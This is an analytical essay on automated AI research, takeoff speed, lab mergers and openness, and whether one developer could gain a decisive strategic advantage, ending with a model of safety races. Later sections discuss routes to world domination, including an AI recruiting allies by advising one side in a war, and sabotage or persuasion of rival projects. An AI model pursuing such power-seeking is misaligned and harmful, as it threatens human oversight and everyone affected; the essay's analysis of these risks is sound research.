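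Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. Because about 80% of the increase came from AI, they calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. In *AI 2027*, the same acceleration comes about five months later than it did in reality. The earlier gradings found reality behind the scenario, but they covered many kinds of prediction, so reality can still be ahead on this measure.

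The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
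| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last estimate moves later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

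The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because they draw on much of the same evidence from one company, including staff reports and Claude's ratings of its own role. The February date also comes from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues investigated why but reached no strong conclusion, so it is hard to know how far to trust the simulations that happen to fit the present situation.

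TasteVal also suggests faster progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they measured into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research taste alone could keep shortening the time between improvements rose from 51% to 88%. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments, and that results from a single chip apply to the largest research projects.

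### Telling a brief speedup from a lasting one

AI research could be automated early without an intelligence explosion following. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) said METR's findings had greatly shortened his timelines but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion. A moderate rise in AI ability had produced a large rise in useful research labour, so that part of the feedback loop was stronger than he had thought. He also argued that a roughly twofold speedup from labour ruled out the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks. Compute could still become a limit later, and some new methods may work well only in larger training runs.

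Even his argument against the strictest claims depends on what caused the speedup. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its research compute, the company has not yet shown how far extra labour alone can speed up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the absence of observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns among METR's central conclusions. This is encouraging for those who expect the loop to continue, but a bottleneck may not be visible until it starts to slow progress.

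*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests more directly whether algorithmic progress can sustain itself. In its model, this requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by more than about 17%. Jaffe and Sherburn recount that the speedups companies had reported by September implied about 9%, but that estimate left out improvements in research taste. With their measurements added, a fully automated company would pass the test for most plausible values of the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it would pass only in the upper half of that range. It would not pass at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

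The two outcomes should therefore look different in several ways.

| What to watch | Brief speedup | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | Levels off or falls back | Keeps rising |
| Pace when research compute stops growing | Slows | Still rises |
| Growing help from AI | Only offsets harder problems | More than offsets them |
| Sources of improvement | Mostly tuning and larger models | A continuing supply of new methods |
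| Results at other companies | Weaker or temporary | Similar where AI does as much of the research |

The second row is the most informative because, unlike a single year of benchmark scores, it separates the effect of the feedback loop from that of the chip supply. If Anthropic trained unusually large models in 2026, its scores would jump and then return to a slower trend, even if the feedback loop hadn't changed. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also so wide that a change in pace from 2 to 2.5 could go unnoticed for months.

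Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that ability is also becoming harder to measure. AI companies hold the most useful data. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, and it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If these evaluators could track both research compute and progress over several generations of models, they could test whether the acceleration continues without continued growth in the supply of chips.

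## How the number of research groups changes the pace

Anthropic is one of several companies automating AI research. Each controls part of the world's AI chips, and they often look for the same improvements. If they worked together, they could avoid repeating one another's work and use all their chips for one programme. But they might try fewer approaches and face less competitive pressure, and very large organisations can be slow.

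### Three groups or one

In a hypothetical example, three equal groups have fully automated their research and share nothing. Each has a third of the compute, has to make every discovery itself, and would take 18 months to get through takeoff.

In the growth equation for automated research, the pace of progress at any given level of software is proportional to *C*^λ, where *C* is compute and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If three equal groups merge, the merged group has three times the compute of each original group, so it progresses 3^λ times as fast. That is about 1.9 times as fast if λ is 0.6 and about 1.4 times if λ is 0.3.

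| Arrangement | Takeoff if λ = 0.6 | Takeoff if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups share nothing | 18 months | 18 months |
| They merge | 9 months | 13 months |
| They stay separate, but share everything and divide up the work | 9 months | 13 months |
| They merge, and the merger halves their efficiency | 19 months | 26 months |

The second and third rows are the same because the equation ignores who owns the chips. If the groups share every improvement immediately and agree on who tries what, they work as a single workforce. In the last row, the same researchers and chips produce half as much progress as they would in a well-run organisation. At λ = 0.6 this loss cancels the gain from merging, and at λ = 0.3 the groups would have made more progress by staying separate.

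Pooling doesn't change *r*, the returns to research effort. If the feedback loop would die out in each of the three groups, it would also die out in the merged one, although software would improve more in any given time.

The example covers only research labour. A merger would also pool the chips the groups use for experiments and training. Three companies that each train a leading model by similar methods do much the same work three times. If they merged, they could train one model with three times the compute, though the largest training runs might take just as long as before.

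The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on λ, which nobody has measured well. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. In the equation, the pace would fall to a quarter if λ is 0.6 and to a half if it is 0.3. It is much less obvious that a company with millions of automated researchers would progress two to four times as fast if it had ten times as many.

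### How many researchers can usefully work at once

Doubling all the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output, because two teams that discover the same algorithm have still produced only one algorithm. A manufacturer that doubles its inputs can at least double its output by making the same goods twice. Extra researchers help only if they can do different tasks at the same time and then combine the results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project.

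In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. Researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse this, because the number of automated researchers could grow much faster than anyone learns to use them in parallel.

Copies of an AI model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this easier coordination to bring a large one-off gain, but there would still be a limit on how many copies could usefully work together. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't make each experiment finish sooner.

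An explosion therefore needs more than an *r* above 1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

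Trammell was writing about automation, but the argument also applies to mergers. If each of the three groups already has as many researchers as it can coordinate, pooling their compute only adds researchers with nothing useful to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a less extreme case, in which researchers first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so each extra researcher adds less. The growth rate of technology is then

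θ × ln *S*

where *S* is research effort, θ is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. This version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If *S* is simply the number of researchers, merging three groups of 1,000 makes progress about 16% faster, and merging three groups of a million makes it only 8% faster. The 18-month takeoff would then shrink to a little under 17 months.

Pooling should therefore help most while researchers are scarce, and less as the automated workforce grows. Its benefit also depends on the kind of problem. According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how to tell whether a huge, well-funded project could build AGI, money speeds up research most when researchers can try several approaches at once and tests give quick results. It helps much less when each problem has to be solved before work on the next can start.

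Experiments could measure these limits. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. A similar experiment could test the effect of merging by dividing a thousand agents into three teams, letting the teams share results in some trials but not in others, and comparing both arrangements with a single team of a thousand.

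### Sharing without merging

Groups can get some of the benefits of a merger by publishing their results. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and wrote freely about their algorithms and ideas. In the short term, more people could use existing techniques. In the long term, researchers would duplicate less work, but companies might invest less because rivals could copy their discoveries.

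Bostrom thought the effect of openness on the pace of AI progress depended on whether the openness was voluntary. If one developer chose to publish more than was commercially best for it, progress would plausibly speed up, especially if it published theory or better research methods. If a law or a strong social norm made every developer publish, progress could speed up or slow down.

Companies would still have reasons to invest under such a rule. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a temporary advantage. A company also needs to do its own research to understand other people's. It may own something that the new idea makes more valuable. For example, a company that owns suitable ore profits from a new mining technique even when others can use it too. And many of the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations.

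Bostrom expected a small increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. That was reasonable when most leading developers already presented their latest work at conferences, but it is less useful for judging a change from near-complete secrecy to full sharing. Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment suggests that some unpublished knowledge is valuable to rivals.

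### What happened when genetic data cost money

The sequencing of the human genome is an unusually good test of how restricted access affects later research. The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, sequenced the genome at the same time and restricted the use of its data. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera could charge for a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, and the public project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

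*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, and 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories used 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others in diagnostic tests.

Some of this gap might have existed anyway, because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes early, so Williams also followed individual genes before and after Celera lost control of them. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003, which had attracted similar research interest beforehand. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but their knowledge of the later group was still behind years afterwards. The extra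 year of restricted access seems to have caused a lasting delay of about a year. Overall, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

### What happened when scientists lost contact

The First World War interrupted the exchange of knowledge more severely. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so the main cause was probably ignorance of the newer work rather than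 refusal to cite it.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists, comparing those whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with those whose fields had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the enemy camp, because Germany led the world in biochemistry. For American biologists, the share was 6%. After 1914, the biochemists' paper output fell by 33% relative to the biologists'.

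The damage came mainly from losing the very best work. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of enemy research lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The results were similar when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they adjusted for each country's war deaths.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The two studies found losses of similar size in very different circumstances. If isolation reduces a group's output by 20 to 30%, restoring access raises it by 25 to 43%. The 43% increase is close to the gain from pooling when λ is 0.3. However, the studies measured papers and diagnostic tests rather than software efficiency.

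Both studies made relative comparisons, which may overstate the loss to science as a whole. A company that avoided a Celera gene may have worked on another gene instead. But the loss may be bigger in AI. Everyone could at least see Celera's data, while an AI company can hide that it has found a better training method. A delay of a few months also matters far more in an 18-month takeoff than in a field that advances over decades.

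AI companies' secrets leak partly because researchers change jobs, which Bostrom considered an important way for ideas to spread. Automation could weaken this channel. Trammell notes that AI models will presumably not leave a company to start a competitor, and that some growth models imply this would greatly help technological development. The company would keep more of the benefit of its discoveries, but its rivals would have to make more of those discoveries themselves. Groups that automate their research may therefore share less than groups of human researchers do, even if their official policies stay the same.

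### Variety of approaches

Separate groups have an advantage when nobody knows which approach will work. If three independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success, trying all three instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 49%. If each has an 80% chance, trying all three raises it from 80% to 99%, a smaller gain for the cost of two extra projects. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force, similarly found that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance sought is large, and early in development, when each project is still cheap.

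Variety also affects how much the groups gain from sharing. In the example with λ = 0.6, the merged group makes 1.9 times as much progress as one group alone. If the three groups stay separate but publish everything, they produce three sets of results, some of which repeat what another group has found. If a little over a third are repeats, the separate groups would match the merged group's progress. With less overlap, they would be faster.

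The overlap could be large for automated researchers. Copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Groups that use different models should repeat one another's mistakes less often. But sharing can reduce this advantage, since Bostrom pointed out that openness makes it easier for everyone to build on the same code. Isolation makes groups' work more varied. After the First World War began in 1914, papers from the two warring camps became less similar by about half a standard deviation, but output still fell among scientists who had depended on the other side.

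A single organization can also pursue a variety of approaches. Nelson was advising a single funder that could pay for several competing projects. A merged AI project could do the same, and could also train its models to think differently from one another, which Trammell expects to become possible eventually. Its managers would need to be willing to keep funding approaches they thought unlikely to work. There is less reason to keep three groups apart when the best approach is already clear and most of the money goes into very large training runs.

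### Rivalry

Celera's entry also shows how competition can speed up research. When the company was formed in May 1998 to sequence the genome within three years, the public project aimed to finish in 2005. It then moved its target to 2003, which it met, and decided to release a rough draft first. Many observers believed it was responding to Celera. If so, rivalry cut the remaining time from seven years to five, making the work 1.4 times as fast, even though the two projects sequenced many of the same genes. Cheaper sequencing might have brought the date forward anyway.

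Williams measured the effect of Celera's restrictions once the company had entered the field. She did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera, since the prospect of selling its data may have drawn it into the field. She suggested that a lump-sum payment for the data might have worked better. The effect of a rule on openness is hard to predict because free data help later researchers but give companies less reason to collect the data.

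Rivalry would have to attract a lot of money to make up for dividing the compute. Three groups that share nothing would each need as much compute as a merged group has to progress as fast, so their total would have to triple, whatever the value of λ. Competition might help bring this about over many years, because investors who fear that a rival will win have a reason to pay for more chips and factories. It can't do so during a takeoff that lasts months, because new chip factories take years to build. At that stage, rivals could speed up mainly by working harder, taking more risks, or moving chips to research from other uses, such as serving customers.

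### Large organisations

Davidson and Hadshar discuss the opposite case, in which the West's leading AI companies become one project. They expect the pooled compute to speed up research but think more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. They don't know which effect would be larger. China might also react by combining its own projects and speeding up, or by trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan.

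Under the growth equation, the merged group in the three-group example is faster unless inefficient organisation slows it by 48% at λ = 0.6, or 28% at λ = 0.3. In the logarithmic version with a million researchers in each group, a slowdown of just over 7% would cancel the gain.

Nobody has good evidence about how large the loss would be for AI. The pace of research depends on thousands of decisions about whom to promote, which experiments to run and when to rewrite bad code. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a merged project has only one management, which may not be the best. Merging also takes time. If it stopped research for four months while engineers combined the companies' code and data, most of the five months gained at λ = 0.3 would be lost. Sharing results avoids much of this disruption, but it requires groups to give rivals their best ideas.

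Collaboration therefore probably speeds up research in most circumstances, especially when researchers are scarce, the groups would otherwise duplicate a lot of work, and the joint organisation is reasonably efficient. The main exception is when the groups cooperate to slow down. For example, a merged project could spend half its compute on safety work that doesn't make its models more capable. With λ at 0.6, it would still progress about 1.3 times as fast as one of the three separate groups. To slow to their pace, it would have to keep two thirds of its compute out of work that makes AI more capable, or wait between models.

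## Whether one group can gain a decisive lead

If research groups stay separate, one may get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. His argument, which Katja Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In the technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size could be decisive in a takeoff that lasts weeks, but matters little in one that lasts decades.

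### How a short takeoff magnifies a lead

Suppose the leading group is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and both progress at the same steady rate.

| Length of takeoff | How far the leader has got when the follower starts |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 6% of the way |
| 18 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 67% |
| 3 months | Finished a month earlier |

Progress may well speed up during takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts 18 months, its pace doubles every six months, and a follower begins the same takeoff four months after the leader. The leader has covered only 8% of the distance to superintelligence when the follower starts. But when the leader gets there, the follower has covered 58%, compared with 78% at a steady pace. Bostrom therefore thought that a project could start its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind.

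The delay stays at four months, but a group gets more done in that time as research speeds up. At ten times today's pace, four months bring as much progress as 40 months do now, which is about the time from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The gap can also close again. If progress levels off, perhaps because software approaches the limit of what existing chips allow, the follower reaches the same level four months after the leader, which gives the leader only about that long to turn its advantage into something lasting. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of US-China rivalry by the think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the US supreme, because the outcome depends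 on the size of the gap in capabilities.

### How far apart developers are now

The best public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

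Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months is probably too low. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

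Open-weight models trail the frontier by a similar amount in hacking ability. A British government institute put this gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model.

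The strongest open models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of China's position. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for some models released by late April 2026, all of which now have newer successors or rivals.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, US | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind, US | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, US | 156.2 |
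| Muse Spark | Meta, US | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | Alibaba, China | 150.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai, China | 149.9 |

The American models score within about four points of one another, and each score is uncertain by several points, so their order is unreliable. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

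Chinese models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that attracted wide attention in January 2025. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival matched it four months after the release, the real lead would be ten months. But the rival may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the groups are.

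### What closes the gap and what widens it

A leader's discoveries reach its rivals when researchers publish them or take them to a new employer, and some developers release whole models. *Why Open Source?* (2026) models AI development as a race and assumes that a team gains from releasing its model because outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and think better of the team, which helps it recruit. Competing teams may also benefit from the release. A rival can also learn from a closed model by training another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation.

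Theft can be quicker, since a trained model is a set of files. But a stolen copy soon becomes outdated during takeoff. If the leader progresses at ten times today's pace and the thief needs two months to get the copy working, the leader will have made another 20 months of progress at today's pace by then. Bostrom thought that even a group closely monitoring a rival might need months to switch to the rival's approach. A commenter on Grace's summary objected that a government with such good surveillance could run the leader's code itself.

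A leader can block many of these channels by keeping its methods secret and its best models inside the company. It can't as easily stop a rival from automating research. If the rival's AI reaches the same level four months later and speeds up research by the same amount, the rival stays four months behind, although the gap in capability grows.

A difference in compute can change the delay between the leader and a follower. In the growth equation with λ at 0.6, a group with half as many chips progresses about two thirds as fast. If the leader needs 18 months for takeoff, a follower with half its compute needs about 27, and a four-month delay grows to 13 months. A follower with twice the leader's compute needs only 12 months, so it finishes two months before the leader. In a three-month takeoff, the extra chips don't help, because the leader finishes before the follower starts.

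*Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a longer contest between a leading and a following bloc. Each bloc develops AI, uses it in its economy and builds computing infrastructure. The paper tests 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counts the leader's advantage as decisive if its income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. The leader gained a decisive advantage in 40 to 60% of the runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment could adjust.

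In 96% of those runs, better AI sped up further AI progress. Another 82 runs reached the threshold without that feedback, almost always because the leader spent its higher income on more computing infrastructure. This could happen even when the technology itself spread fairly freely.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which assumptions the author chose to test. The results are more useful for showing how the follower's options vary. In one test, the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then slowed the leader's AI progress and limited its ability to expand. This prevented a decisive advantage in over 90% of the runs driven by investment, but in only 12% of the runs driven by an intelligence explosion. Acting earlier worked better, even when the action was weaker.

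Most of these simulated contests lasted much longer than a takeoff that takes months. The median time to a decisive advantage was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, although the fastest runs took three. The model leaves out military power and alliances.

### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff

Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many groups advancing together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast for the sake of argument but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

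He began with military history, estimating that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be three years to about four months. The gaps Epoch AI measured are at the lower end of that range, so they would be enough only if progress were close to 100 times as fast.

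Kokotajlo argued that one project can gain a decisive lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined, answering the common objection that no project could produce that many. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries as well as any it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead of the others, even if it made only a small share of all discoveries.

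He also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but it needed another four years to make its own. A leading group also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries quickly to survive, since AI companies can go for years without making a profit.

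In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing when the first is a year ahead, and leaks then cut its lead to six months. He compared that lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but progress 10 to 100 times as fast would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below the 30 years his argument relies on.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a more serious flaw in his argument. When everyone speeds up, the same number of secrets gives the leader a shorter lead. If the leader has 120 secret ideas and its rival finds 10 a month, the lead is a year. If public advances then make everyone ten times as fast, the rival can find 120 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader needs 1,200 secrets to stay a year ahead. His argument is strongest when most of the leader's progress comes from its own AI, and much weaker in a world like the one Christiano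 describes, where most progress is shared.

Other groups could also share their results with one another and exclude the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. This obstacle seems likely to matter less once AI does most of the research, since allies could then combine their chips and exchange models.

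### From a lead in AI to power over others

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to have superintelligence might gain this advantage by automating almost the whole economy, rapidly building an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed, or stopping rival projects through sabotage or persuasion. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative but plausible.

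Several ways to gain a decisive lead require factories. If a new weapon takes two years to build and test, and the follower completes its design four months after the leader, the follower can start building 20 months before the leader's weapon is ready. To extend its lead beyond four months, the leader would have to build faster than its rival, for example with robots that the rival does not have.

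Cyberattacks need no factories, and Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of an area where a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But a follower could still launch attacks of its own. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The leader might be able to protect its own systems from such attacks, but a large lead in AI doesn't guarantee that.

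Christiano expected the benefits of AI to spread, as those of most technologies have. In a contribution to Grace's summary, he wrote that a small group usually sells or leases its technology because it is worth more when more people use it. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. That was a strong objection to the idea of a decisive lead in 2014, but AI companies have since grown much larger. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. A group with that much to spend would need to become only about 150 times as productive to reach the same output.

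Selling AI also spreads its power. Grace pointed out that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without forming a single power, because different customers would control them. A company that keeps its best models internal avoids this, but gives up the revenue from selling access to them.

A group might also gain power without producing more than everyone else. Commenters on Grace's summary discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Some objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between humans. This seems a fair answer, though governments are already watching AI companies, whereas those empires knew almost nothing about the Spaniards.

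The history of nuclear weapons gives less reason to think that a technological lead allows conquest. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. One commenter thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so.

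Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its home country's government starts with far more armed force, can monitor the company and can take it over. The company would have to become too powerful to stop before officials understood what was happening. This would be easier if its best models were secret and takeoff lasted weeks.

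No higher authority could take over a project run by a national government. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed to make advanced chips, unless the project gave them access to its models. Withholding parts would be a weak threat if takeoff lasted a few months, because the leader could complete the takeoff with chips it already had.

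## How rivalry between groups affects safety

When finishing first brings great power, a group can improve its chances by skipping safety work, even though an accident could harm everyone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In most versions of the model, adding groups makes disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does telling the groups how capable they and their rivals are.

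### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, *n* groups race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The group with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A group with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a less capable group with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8.

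Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the winner in this example has a 60% chance of causing one. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so skill usually decides the race when μ is large. When μ is close to 0, the groups are almost equally skilled and win mainly by taking risks.

Each group values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A group doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

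Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no group could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. For example, two reckless groups might both prefer to both be careful, but neither gains by being careful alone. Groups could gradually reach such an equilibrium if each cut its precautions a little in response to the others.

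### What the groups know

In the simplest case, no group knows any group's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. In this case all the groups are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one group lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a rival's win into its own is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the group might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

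*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

Each group chooses a safety level *s* of μ/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of groups, *e* is the enmity between them, and μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins. If this comes to more than 1, the groups choose complete safety. With five groups, an *e* of 1 and a μ of 2, *s* is 0.4. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a group's chance of winning by 0.005, an expected gain of 0.002. But it would also make the group's own AI less safe in the one-in-five chance that it wins, an expected loss of 0.01/5, or 0.002, so the group has no reason to cut further. Adding groups reduces safety because each group is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

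In the second case, each group knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. Stronger groups can then afford to be more careful:

*s* = *x*/*T*, where *T* = *en* − *e* + 1

In the third case, everyone knows every capability, and the winner's safety depends on its lead Δ (delta) over the second group:

*s* = Δ/*e*

Again, *s* can't exceed 1 in either formula. The third one comes from the second group's choice. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, which gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second group would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second group has no reason to try to overtake, though it would have one if the leader were any more careful.

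In both of these cases the most capable group wins, and averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

- If each group knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*T*) when μ is below *T*, and *T*^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*) otherwise.
- If all capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*).

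The table shows the results when *e* is 1 and μ is 2.

| What the groups know | Risk with two groups | Risk with five groups |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Groups are safer when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would let them win. Public knowledge of their positions is most dangerous when the two best groups are level, because the gap between them, Δ, is then zero and the winner takes no precautions. In spring 2026, the leading American companies' public models were nearly level.

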